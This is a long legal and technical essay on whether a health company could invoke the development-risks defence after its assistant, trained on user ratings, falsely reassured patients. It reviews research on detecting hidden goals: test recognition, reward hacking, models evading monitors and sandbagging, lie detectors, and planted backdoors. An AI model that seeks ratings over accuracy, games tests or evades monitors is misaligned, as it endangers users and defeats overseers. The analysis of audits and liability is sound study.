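The natural language autoencoder, which AuditBench did not include, may be the method that most weakens the company's case. One model describes another model's internal numbers in words, and a second model predicts the numbers from the description, which encourages informative descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report that auditors commonly use the method before a model is released. They mention that Anthropic's researchers used it while training Claude Opus 4.8 and found cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned grading. If researchers could find this in one model in 2026, the company will have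 trouble arguing that no one could have found a concern with ratings in another.

The company can reply that, as Bazzani and Mossing acknowledge, the descriptions often contain false claims, which makes them hard to rely on. Their improvements reduced the problem, but they tested these on a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. An auditor of the health assistant would want to predict whether a change in the prompt would change the model's behaviour, and Bazzani and Mossing cite experiments in which such descriptions were no better at this than the plain transcript.

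### Models that recognise a test

The company can also argue that thousands of passed black-box tests prove little if the model behaves well whenever a conversation looks like a test. A model "recognises" a test in this sense if it can tell test conversations from real ones better than chance, which need not involve any awareness.

Current models can tell tests from real conversations. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of both and asked which were which. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each family of closed models did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also found that researchers could separate test prompts from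 ordinary ones by reading the internal numbers of all six models studied.

Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that later served as AuditBench's investigator. In an explanation quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the company said the model had shown many clear signs of recognising the scenarios as tests, so it did not trust the results to represent real behaviour. Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5 described rates of test recognition as "significant, and not always verbalized", so auditors cannot rely on the model to mention it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

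An expert could use this to give a plausible explanation of the health assistant's behavior. In a conversation that looks like a medical exam, the likely raters are doctors, who reward accuracy, so an assistant that aims for high ratings gives accurate advice. With a frightened member of the public, it gives comfort instead. The assistant would pass every formal test and still fail patients, because it aims for high ratings in both cases.

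A model that recognises a test may not behave differently as a result. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can tell tests from real use when asked. They cite several studies in which researchers altered the internal patterns associated with this recognition and safety-relevant behaviour changed, which suggests that recognition can affect behaviour. But *A Calibrated Instrument* cites work by Knecht and others, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested. The company would therefore have to show that its own assistant gave better advice in tests than in real use, and that no accessible method could have eliminated that difference.

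At least two methods might have detected the hidden goal. One is to adjust the model's internal numbers. *A Calibrated Instrument* also describes 2025 work by Hua and others, who did this to a model that behaved differently when it recognised a test, and made it behave during a test as it did with real users. The other method is to read real conversations instead of running tests. The company runs the assistant on its own servers, so from the first day of sales it has a growing record of what the assistant tells people with urgent symptoms. Doctors could review a sample if privacy rules allow it. If a court considers the knowledge available throughout the time the company controls the assistant, the assistant's ability to recognise tests explains why the company missed the defect before launch, but does little to defend the company against a claim by a patient injured two years later.

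### What researchers say their methods cannot establish

Published admissions by the people who develop these methods may persuade a judge more than any benchmark. An obvious one to cite is *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), which Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote in a personal capacity. He explains why he no longer believes that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He argues that current tools have inherent errors and that models seem to store many concepts in overlapping patterns that are hard to separate. He concludes that neither interpretability nor black-box testing offers high reliability.

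The post as a whole is less helpful to the company. Nanda writes mainly about AI systems far more intelligent than people, and by high reliability he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. A method can be far less reliable than that and still find a health assistant's bad habit. He also argues for combining imperfect tools, which is roughly what the patient's expert will say the company should have done.

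*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, which they need to measure how well a detector works. A model that states a falsehood may be trying to mislead someone, but it may also be playing a role, repeating a trained reflex, or responding to a prompt that has changed what it treats as true. Without reliable labels, nobody can say how often a detector would catch actual deception. The company's expert could use this to argue that, as of late 2025, researchers had no validated tool for finding deceptive aims.

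The company's difficulty is that the three researchers restrict their argument to strategic deception. They exclude, for example, excessive flattery and validation by chatbots, because testers can readily measure such behaviour from the outputs. Telling a patient with chest pain that all is well looks much more like that excluded behaviour than like strategic deception.

*Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that behavioural tests cannot support a claim that hidden objectives are absent, because they show only what a model does in the test environment. It also acknowledges the objection that interpretability is too immature to fill the gap. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in their long survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) that it is unclear whether current interpretability methods are sufficient for the failures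 that behavioural tests handle badly. The expert can cite both papers to say that researchers in behavioural testing and interpretability doubt each other's methods, and that both groups have reason to.

All of this supports the claim that no test can prove a model free of hidden goals, but the company needs to show that no test could have found the defect in this model. Doctors find tumours every day, even though they cannot prove that a patient has no cancer anywhere in the body. The patient's lawyer should object each time an expert treats the first claim as proof of the second. The argument will sound persuasive because the quotations are genuine and their authors are eminent.

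### Behaviours that no efficient test can find

One result seems to support the second claim directly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant in certain models a behaviour that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the model's internals. A mathematical proof of undetectability is about the strongest evidence possible for a defence that depends on what science allows anyone to discover.

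But the theorem shows only that such models can exist, and the company has to prove that the goal in the model it sold could not have been detected. In the theorem, someone plants the behaviour deliberately and by special means. The health assistant acquired its goal from ordinary training on users' ratings, and no one was trying to hide anything. An ordinary patient set off the bad advice by describing ordinary symptoms, and a tester could have typed the same words.

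*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) narrows the theorem's reach slightly further by proving that cryptographic protection of this kind cannot arise when the hidden rule enters a model only through the labels on its training examples. All the known constructions require someone to insert the rule deliberately by another route. The proof concerns whether a defender can reconstruct the hidden rule from examples of it in action, not whether a defender can detect that a rule is there, so it does not refute the earlier theorem. But it suggests that such undetectable behaviour is unlikely to arise by accident.

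The company would also struggle to prove that its assistant was one of these models. If no efficient test can detect the planted behaviour, the company's own experts cannot detect it either, so the company would need a confession or records from whoever planted it. If that person was an employee, the company would have to argue that nobody could have discovered a defect its own employee had planted.

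## The injured person's case: the goal could have been found, or its risk was known

The patient has two arguments against the company's evidence and needs only one to succeed. The methods argument is that accessible techniques could have exposed the dangerous advice before the injury. The known-risk argument is that researchers already knew this kind of training can give a model a hidden goal, so the company sold the assistant at its own risk. On this argument, it doesn't matter whether anyone could have found the goal in this particular model, so detection rates are decisive only for the methods argument.

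### A planted goal that three of four teams found

The patient's expert would probably start with an experiment that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, because the goal they planted closely resembles the health assistant's. Developers often train a model with a reward model, a separate program that scores answers in place of human raters. Reward models have biases, meaning they give high scores to some features of an answer that people don't want. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes how one team trained a language model to exploit known biases of this kind and not to reveal that it was doing so. Other teams, who did not know the goal, then audited the model using behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data.

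Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the goal. According to Google DeepMind, the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without that data failed.

A developer always has more access than the team that failed, because it assembled the training data itself and holds the weights. The company's lawyer will cite that team's failure, but the defence depends on whether the knowledge of the time allowed someone to discover the defect, and an outsider's failure with less access is weak evidence that it did not. The same is true of a later auditing game that Sheshadri and colleagues mention, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed in tests.

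The company's better reply is that when researchers plant a goal, they may leave clear traces in the training data, and an auditor who searches the data may simply be finding those traces. The health assistant's data would not contain such traces, because nobody planted anything in it.

But that data does include the users' ratings. Suppose it contains 4,000 conversations about chest pain, in which users gave reassuring answers an average of 4.6 stars and answers that sent them to hospital an average of 3.1. Anyone who compared the two averages would see that the training rewarded reassurance. The company would then know to test whether the model had learned to seek ratings, though the averages alone would not prove that it had.

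### Lie detectors do badly on trained models

The next piece of evidence, a study of lie detectors for language models, mostly favours the company. These tools estimate whether a model's statement conflicts with what the model otherwise treats as true. If one worked reliably, an auditor could ask the health assistant whether it was trying to earn good ratings and check any denial. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four such detectors at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body.

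Two of the detectors are probes, simple classifiers that look for a pattern in the model's internal numbers. One examines these numbers while the model gives its answer, and the other examines them as the model replies yes or no to a follow-up question about whether it lied. The third detector measures how strongly the model leans towards yes on each of 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions put to it after the suspect answer, because earlier researchers found that these leanings shift after a lie. The fourth is another AI model, which reads the whole conversation, including the reasoning the tested model wrote before answering, and grades how likely a lie is.

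Cooney and colleagues first told 31 open-weight models to lie about trivia questions. All four detectors worked fairly well and tended to do better on more capable models. Then the researchers trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One of these models treated every user as a woman. It chose feminine word forms when it translated the user's sentences into French, but when asked directly, it denied having any information about the user's gender.

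The table gives the median balanced accuracy of the three detectors that do not read the written reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
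| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The company's expert will say that the health assistant belongs in the right-hand column because its goal came from training. Some evidence supports blaming the training itself. When Cooney and colleagues produced the gender behaviour with a written instruction instead, the "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85. The detector that reads the written reasoning did better on the trained models, at 0.82. But the researchers had discarded responses whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, which gave that detector an advantage it might not have with a real product. They conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

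That conclusion doesn't undermine the patient's claim, which is about dangerous advice and doesn't require showing that the assistant lied. Cooney and colleagues distinguish high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs from the more modest use of a detector as one of several tools in an audit, which they think is still plausible. They add that an auditor who wants to prevent harm cares about harmful behaviour, whatever the model believes.

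Cooney and colleagues' study also weakens some of the company's other evidence. They examined seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Many were built on Llama 3.3 70B, the model that AuditBench used. A detector that looks for concealed knowledge will find nothing in a model that has only learned to recite a denial, so the test models may have caused some of the detectors' past failures. But Cooney and colleagues apply the same caution to past successes, so the patient cannot discard the failures and still rely on the successes.

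The patient's expert should also be careful with older figures. A 2025 study of the answer probe reported that it caught at least 96% of lies with a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

### Intentions that show up in harmless-looking answers

A method from October 2026 is more promising for the patient. It uses a base model, which is a language model that has learned to predict text but has not yet had the further training that turns it into an assistant. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, writes two short descriptions of an assistant, one for each suspected intention. The base model then calculates how probable a given answer is after each description. The score for one answer is

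log P(answer | description A) − log P(answer | description B),

and Amram adds up the scores of many answers to the same set of questions. A positive total favours description A. In one example, advice about a lazy member of a group project scored +0.7 for "secretly wants to harm the user" against "secretly wants to be the user's friend". That means the base model found the advice about twice as likely after the first description. One such score is weak evidence, but thirty of them can add up to a good deal.

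In the main test, Amram instructed a small model, Olmo 3 7B, to secretly want to harm the user but to behave helpfully because it had no opportunity to do harm. The model then answered 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier hands over $20 too much change. Amram removed every answer that looked harmful or unusual. Using 30 answers at a time, the method distinguished the secretly harmful model from one without such an instruction, with an AUROC of 0.94 (guessing scores 0.5). GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 when shown the same answers and asked which instruction had produced them, and Olmo itself scored 0.36.

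The health company would have had what it needed to try this. It has its own base model, or could have used someone else's, because Amram found that a base model from a different family could also detect the secret desire to harm. The two descriptions are easy to write: one is of an assistant that wants to give accurate medical advice, and the other is of an assistant that secretly wants a high rating. Amram published the method and its code about three months before the assistant launched in January 2027.

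The company still has substantial objections. The intentions in Amram's models came from written instructions, while the assistant's came from training. Amram does report that some of the signal survived when a second model learned from the first one's outputs, which narrows this difference. The models were also far smaller than a commercial assistant. The method failed to tell the two secret desires apart when the models wrote strings of numbers instead of advice, and it compares only intentions that someone has thought to describe. An honest expert would call it a good lead but would not promise that it would have exposed this goal.

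A good lead may help the patient a lot, because the company bears the burden of proof and must give a reason to think the method would have failed. In AuditBench's best results, one tool exposed a particular bias in 15 of 16 runs. Together with the 2026 literature, these results make it hard to say that investigators had nothing to work with.

### What developers found before release

Besides experiments with small models, the patient can show what developers were finding in their own commercial models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes an assessment before release in September 2026. Anthropic combined behavioural tests, white-box methods, a review of training data, monitoring of internal use and reports from outside testers. Staff read hundreds of transcripts by hand, and automated tools generated tens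 of thousands more.

The most useful finding for the patient came from training. Anthropic discovered that some of its computer-use exercises had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing passwords and other credentials, and that related cheating had spread to exercises the model had not trained on. It then audited every exercise in that part of the training and removed the faulty ones from future runs. The health company could have reviewed its ratings in the same way.

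Anthropic's monitoring of internal use also caught the model working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. In the earlier example, the health assistant gave false reassurance in 200 out of 2,000 urgent conversations (10%) when the rating box was on the screen. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic was monitoring for particular kinds of misconduct, but a developer in 2026 could evidently notice behaviour a thousand times rarer than the behaviour that injured the patient.

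An online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, *Section 4a*, also supports the injured person's case. According to the summary, interpretability methods regularly showed patterns associated with concealment while the model was breaking rules, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of it.

The company will quote the passages about what these assessments missed. Anthropic says that outside evaluators, not its own tests, caught the model reading files beyond its test environment and caught the more serious incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. It searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for such incidents and reported three in July 2026. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic still rated the overall alignment risk as very low for Claude Opus 5. By September it rated the risk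 as low, because the incidents had made it less certain.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra also contains both reassuring and worrying results. Astra did better than its predecessor in alignment tests, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks it drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When researchers pushed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. In its longer report, quoted by the news site Transformer, OpenAI wrote that it "would likely be unable to catch" the model if it secretly underperformed in tests.

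None of this rules out a hidden goal. Anthropic reports only that its monitoring found no long-running strategic deception, and it lists blind spots in its tests, such as thin coverage of very long tasks. The company's expert can fairly say that the world's best-equipped laboratories did not claim certainty. But those laboratories worried mostly about behaviour that is very rare or that a capable model might deliberately conceal. False reassurance about chest pain is neither, at least if someone tests for it under realistic conditions.

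The company also takes a risk when it relies on these admissions. A developer's published statement that its tests can miss misbehaviour supports the claim that this defect was hard to find. But it is also a public warning that such defects may exist, so the injured person can use it to argue that the risk was known.

### Infected blood and the known-risk rule

The main authority for that argument is the High Court of Justice's *A and Others v National Blood Authority and Others* (2001). The 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions or blood products on or after 1 March 1988, because a small number of donors carried the virus.

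At the start of the period there was no screening test for hepatitis C. Doctors knew that transfusions sometimes transmitted a form of hepatitis that was neither type A nor type B, but they could not tell which bags of blood would transmit it. Two surrogate tests measured other things in the blood that often accompany the infection, but Britain did not use them routinely. A test for antibodies to the virus became known in 1989. Japan began screening with it late that year, and Britain did so in September 1991.

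The blood authorities argued that the defence applies to each individual product, so a defect was undiscoverable if nobody could have found the infection in the bag that a claimant received. Mr Justice Burton rejected this. He held that once accessible information shows that a type of product can have a defect, a producer who keeps selling it does so "at his own risk", even if the producer cannot identify which items are affected.

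Burton based this on the purpose of the defence. The Directive's drafters wanted to avoid discouraging innovation, so they protected producers against dangers that nobody knew about. On the blood authorities' reading, the defence would also have covered dangers well known in the field, provided they were hard to find in a given item. The blood service's obligation to supply hospitals made no difference. The health company chose to sell its assistant, so its position is, if anything, weaker.

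This point decided the outcome for many of the claimants. Burton found that the two surrogate tests together would have caught only about 40% of infected donations, so if the blood authorities' reading of the law had been right, the defence would have succeeded for infections before 1 March 1990. Because he held that the risk was known, the defence failed for the whole period.

One of Burton's alternative findings also helps the patient with the methods argument. The blood authorities said the surrogate tests could not have "discovered" the defect because they did not detect the hepatitis C virus. He thought a defect counts as discovered if a precaution eliminates it, even when nobody identifies what it is. By that reasoning, the defect would count as discovered if a test led the company to stop the false reassurance, even if nobody learned about the goal behind it.

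The judgment comes from an English trial court interpreting the 1985 Directive, so it does not bind the courts of EU member states applying the 2024 text. CMS's *The Hepatitis C case*, a short note by a law firm, calls parts of it questionable, but mainly criticises the ruling that an unavoidable defect is still a defect and does not attack the ruling on known risks. Burton also noted that some readers took the German mineral water case to mean that the defence is never available for a non-standard product, meaning one that is dangerous because it differs from the normal product. Burton would allow the defence for such a product the first time the problem appears, while nobody yet knows about it.

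### How specific the known risk must be

To rely on the blood case, the patient has to treat models as the judge treated bags of blood. Developers train many models on ratings, some of those models acquire hidden goals, and nobody can be sure in advance which ones. A developer that sells one anyway accepts the risk that the model has a hidden goal.

The company will reply that a language model is more like a new drug than like blood. Blood is a single, well-understood product, and the experts knew both the disease and how patients caught it. Every drug company knows that new drugs sometimes have side effects that trials miss, but nobody thinks this general knowledge makes each new side effect a known risk. If it did, no drug company could ever rely on the defence, and the exemption that the drafters of the 1985 Directive created for drugs would never apply. The company can add that every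 copy of the assistant has the same weights, so its defect belongs to the whole product line, whereas Burton was dealing with a few bad bags of blood among many good ones.

So the dispute turns on how precisely the patient can describe what researchers knew. The possible descriptions run from very general to very specific:

- AI systems can behave in ways that their developers did not expect.
- Training on ratings can teach a model to seek ratings at the expense of accuracy.
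- Chatbots trained on users' ratings sometimes reassure people who need urgent care.
- This company's assistant does so.

Knowledge of the last kind would defeat the defence on any reading. The most general statement is too weak, as the drug example shows. If the patient can prove that researchers had published the third statement before the injury, the case looks much like the blood case, in which doctors knew about a disease and how patients caught it before they could screen for it. Scott Winters's complaint against OpenAI alleges something similar about medical advice, but an allegation in a lawsuit is not scientific knowledge.

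The hardest question is whether the second statement is enough, and the patient has strong evidence on it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues could plant a goal of exploiting a scoring system in a model because researchers already knew that scoring systems have exploitable biases. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its own training had rewarded cheating and that the cheating had spread. Both reports are public, so under the objective test of knowledge they count against the health company even if none of its staff had read them. The company also chose to train on users' ratings, which this research had identified as a hazard. That is much closer to a known risk than the general fact that AI can surprise people. A judge could still decide that a warning about ratings in general did not reveal a danger to people with chest pain, and no court has yet said how specific the knowledge has to be.

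Many of the developers' other warnings help the patient's case less because they describe different dangers. OpenAI warned about models secretly underperforming in tests, and Anthropic about models breaking into outside systems. A lawyer who combines all these warnings into one exhibit labelled "known risks of AI" will again be describing the risk in the most general terms.

California used a developer's record in this way when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state's attorney general had investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026), and the attorney general alleges that the company "endangered the public" (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate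 safeguards*, 2026). No court has made a finding on these allegations. The case also concerns security practices under American law, so even a victory for California would not establish that a hidden goal in another company's model was a known risk in the European sense.

### Unpredictability as an accepted risk

Some scholars would not require the patient to find a specific warning. Izquierdo Grau reports that Jean-Sébastien Borghetti and Piotr Machnikowski, who both write on product liability, oppose letting producers use the defence when an algorithm makes an unpredictable decision. In their view, unpredictability is inherent in products that contain AI, so the producer accepts that risk when it sells one.

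Izquierdo Grau agrees, using the example of a self-driving car. The car's decisions are based on data from its own journeys and from other cars in the fleet, which makes them more predictable than they look. Some unpredictability remains, but it is implicit in any product with AI and so "cannot be considered an unknown risk". Izquierdo Grau also quotes an opposing view from Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas, who expected the defence to play a key role for automated vehicles, especially those with learning algorithms, despite the very high requirements for proving it.

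The inherent-risk argument is appealing as a way of allocating losses, because the company earns money from a technology it does not fully understand and can insure itself or raise its prices, while the patient can do neither. It is weaker as an interpretation of the defence. Knowing that a product is unpredictable means knowing that it may have undiscovered defects, which is true of most new technology and is the situation the defence was written for. The argument also fits a hidden goal rather badly. An assistant that aims for high ratings errs in a consistent direction, and its bad advice is fairly easy to predict once someone knows about the goal. If the company is right, researchers did not know about this particular tendency.

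The text of the 2024 Directive gives the company two further replies. The first relies on Article 11, under which the question is whether anyone could have discovered the "defectiveness". The company will say that a warning about a technology does not reveal the defectiveness of a product that uses it. The patient can answer that the 1985 wording, "the existence of the defect", was no more favourable to claimants, and Burton still read it generically.

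The company's other reply is harder to answer. The legislature extended the Directive to software and kept the defence for it, while letting member states exclude the defence for specific categories of product. Izquierdo Grau, writing while the text was still being negotiated, thought such a power essential so that states could stop producers from invoking the defence for AI. But no state would need that power for AI if AI's unpredictability already made the defence unavailable. A court that accepted the inherent-risk argument in full would be excluding the defence for AI, a decision the Directive leaves to national parliaments.

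The patient can argue more narrowly that the known risk is that training on ratings produces models that seek ratings. The defence would then still cover other defects in AI systems, including kinds of failure that nobody has described yet. This argument is consistent with the legislature's decision to keep the defence for software, and it is closer to what the court decided in Burton.

### What happens if the known-risk argument succeeds

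A company that loses on this point may try to use the known risk as a defence. Burton accepted that a product with a known risk may not be defective if the public fully knows about the risk and accepts it. The health company could point to the warning under its chat window that AI can make mistakes, and argue that everyone understands what that means. This defence failed in the blood case because the public did not know about the infection, although doctors did. Burton held that what the medical profession knew was irrelevant to what patients were entitled to expect.

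The health company is in much the same position. Experts' knowledge of a risk can defeat the defence, but only the public's knowledge and acceptance of it can make the product non-defective. In 2026 researchers write openly about models that learn to please whoever scores them, but a person with chest pain who opens a health app has probably never heard of the problem. A general notice that the assistant can make mistakes does not tell that person that it tends to err by being too reassuring. A warning that did say so would leave few people wanting to use the assistant, but it might strengthen the company's argument that the product was not defective.

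If the court accepts that the risk was known, it does not need to decide whether an auditor could have found the goal in this model. The AuditBench figures, the lie detectors and the dispute over what counts as a realistic test become irrelevant to the defence. The experts would only need to explain what researchers had published about training on ratings, and when.

The court might hear the detection evidence anyway. Burton ruled for the claimants on the law but still examined the evidence on testing, in case his reading of the defence was wrong. A judge in the patient's case could sensibly do the same, especially as the legal point is unsettled under the new Directive. Both sides would therefore have to prepare expert evidence on detection methods.

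## The case for excluding the experts, and the rules on admissibility

The patient and the company would each hire an expert on detection methods, but a court might refuse to hear either one. Research on hidden goals is only a few years old, and a judge could conclude that nobody yet knows enough to say what an audit would have found. American courts have especially detailed rules on excluding experts, which makes those rules a good test of this argument, although a claim under the European Directive would go to courts with different rules.

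Suppose the patient lives in Missouri and sues in federal court, claiming that the company failed to warn users about false reassurance. Under Missouri law, the company must prove the state-of-the-art defence, while federal rules govern which experts the jury hears. The company's expert wants to testify that no method available at release would have found the hidden goal, and the patient's expert wants to testify that an interpretability audit would have.

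### The argument that the field is too young

A lawyer who wanted to exclude both experts would have several arguments. Detection methods change within months. The published detection rate of one lie detector for language models fell sharply when other researchers corrected a threshold. Most experiments that measure detection rates use goals that the researchers planted. Auditors have no recognised qualification, and researchers still disagree about when a model has a goal.

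Jurors would also struggle to judge the testimony for themselves. Baker and Hobart (2025) warn in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* that jurors may assume AI evidence has the backing of science and give it too much weight. Their guide is a chapter in the official handbook for American federal judges, the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* by Gostin, Cabrera and colleagues (2025). An expert with a chart of a model's internal numbers and a pattern labelled "seeking approval" could be very persuasive, even if the label was wrong.

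OpenAI made an argument of this kind in March 2026, when it asked a judge to exclude the AI researcher Stuart Russell from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Local News Matters reports that OpenAI accepted Russell's academic credentials but called his opinions personal views without adequate scientific authority. A developer relying on the development risks defence would have to persuade a court of the opposite, that AI safety experts can reliably say what could and could not have been discovered.

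Those who want the experts excluded are right that much of the evidence is weak. But American judges look at the particular opinion and how the expert reached it, rather than excluding experts because their field is new.

### From Frye to Daubert

The older American test did favour established fields. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of polygraph evidence because the technique had not gained "general acceptance" among scientists. A judge who applied *Frye* could largely rely on whether most people in the relevant profession accepted a technique. New York and Illinois are among the states that still use versions of this test.

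The US Supreme Court abandoned it for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families claimed that Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, had caused birth defects. Their experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of earlier epidemiological studies, and the trial judge excluded them because scientists did not generally accept those methods as proof of causation. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance was not the only test under Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony. Instead the judge must act as a gatekeeper and check that the testimony is both relevant and reliable. *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (National Academies, 2025), another chapter of the judges' handbook, lists the five factors that the Court suggested:

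- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and whether anyone has
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people use it
- how widely the relevant scientists accept it

The factors are a guide, so an expert can fail one or two and still testify. The families in *Daubert* still lost when the case went back to the appeals court. Their experts had done the relevant research for the lawsuit and had not explained their methods, and nobody had reviewed the research. The court wanted something more objective than the experts' qualifications and assurances.

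In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed industrial chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on a study in which infant mice developed a different cancer after exposure to PCBs. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of the experts' testimony because the "analytical gap" between the studies and their conclusion was too great. An expert cannot close such a gap just by asserting that the conclusion follows. Justice Stevens dissented on this point, arguing that the experts could rely on all the studies taken together, even if no single one proved causation.

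*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the reliability requirement to engineers and other experts who rely on technical skill or experience. A tyre expert had devised his own four-part test for whether bad inflation had caused a blowout. He concluded that the tyre was defective, even though some of his indicators pointed to bad inflation. The Supreme Court upheld his exclusion and held that experts must be as rigorous in court as they are in their ordinary work. An AI auditor's testimony must therefore meet the reliability requirement even if the auditor describes auditing as a craft.

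### The 2023 amendment

Rule 702 now contains most of this case law. *New Federal Rule of Evidence Rule 702* (Lasker and Leader, 2024) reproduces the rule's text, which allows a qualified expert to testify only if the party calling the expert "demonstrates to the court that it is more likely than not" that four conditions hold. The conditions are that the testimony will help the jury, that it is based on sufficient facts or data, that it comes from reliable principles and methods, and that the opinion "reflects a reliable application" of those methods to the case.

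The quoted words come from an amendment that took effect on 1 December 2023 after six years of work by a judicial committee, as its reporter recounts in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (Capra, 2024). The standard already existed, but many judges had been admitting experts whose data or reasoning looked weak and leaving the jury to decide how much that mattered. The committee called this an incorrect application of the rule. The judge must now be satisfied on all four conditions before the jury hears the expert's testimony. Any remaining weaknesses, such as the expert's failure to read every relevant study, affect only how much weight the jury gives that testimony.

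The amendment also targets experts who use a sound method but overstate what it can show. The National Academies cite a specialist who testified to the precise location of a defendant's phone, although the technology could only place it within a general area. An appeals court held that the trial judge should not have allowed this. In another case, the court let a fibre analyst testify, partly because she told the jury that her method could never show that two fibres came from the same source.

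Lasker and Leader, who edited their guide for an association of defence lawyers, argue that the amendment overrules a large body of lenient decisions. Lasker also co-wrote the 2015 article that prompted the committee's review. A strict rule usually benefits manufacturers, because claimants usually bear the burden of proof and need experts to meet it, but it works against a manufacturer that has to prove a defence.

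### "No available method would have found this goal"

Baker and Hobart advise judges to first identify exactly what they are testing, and to apply the *Daubert* factors to a particular application rather than to "AI" as a whole. They discuss evidence that AI systems generate, such as facial recognition matches, and when they wrote, they knew of no court that had applied the factors to such evidence. Their advice applies directly to audits in which an AI investigator searches the model, and is useful for other audits too.

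The company's expert makes two claims. The first is about how well each known method works, and the second is that, given those results, none of the methods would have exposed this particular goal. The research on individual methods satisfies the factors fairly well, but the second claim does not.

Researchers test detection methods on models with planted goals, and at least one appeals court has accepted a similar test. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), the disputed method was STRmix, software that estimates whether a person contributed to a mixed DNA sample. Laboratories had tested it on mixtures they made themselves, so they knew whose DNA was in each. The court counted this in the software's favour. The expert could also run each 2027 method on a preserved copy of the health assistant. But the expert cannot test a method missing from the expert's list, and a single missing method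 could make the opinion wrong. A judge should therefore ask how the expert searched the literature and why the search stopped where it did.

Publication is helpful under *Daubert* but not essential, which matters because researchers in this field post much of their work online before peer review. Others can still scrutinize that work, as they did when they found the fault in the lie detector's released code. The company's own model is harder for outsiders to scrutinize because they do not have its weights. Baker and Hobart find it hard to imagine credible peer review without access to the algorithm, its weights and its data. The company could give independent researchers that access before the trial. It would also help if the expert relied on a literature survey from 2027, since the appeals court in *Daubert* gave more credit to research done independently of the lawsuit.

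The error rate is the expert's biggest problem. Benchmarks such as AuditBench supply rates for one method at a time, while the opinion concerns every method together. Suppose the expert shows that each of five methods finds this kind of goal only 30% of the time. If their failures were independent of one another, the chance that all five would miss it would be

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17,

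so at least one of them would find it about 83% of the time. Failures are probably not independent, because a goal that is hard for one tool to find may be hard for the others too, and that would bring the 83% down. But the expert would need evidence of how far the failures overlap. Without it, the low individual rates do not support the conclusion, and the opinion has a gap like the one in *Joiner*.

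There is no agreed standard for what a thorough audit includes. STRmix had guidelines from a national association of forensic laboratories, whereas Baker and Hobart describe the operating standards for AI as voluntary, if they exist at all. This matters more for the company than for the patient, because the company's expert is claiming that a thorough audit would have missed the hidden goal.

Many researchers would accept that no current test can prove a model free of hidden goals, but far fewer would accept that no test that existed in January 2027 could have detected this assistant's goal. Baker and Hobart draw a similar distinction with driverless cars, where people may accept the general idea without accepting that a particular car is ready for the road. A judge applying *Frye* would face the same difficulty, because the company needs scientists to accept the narrower claim about this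 assistant.

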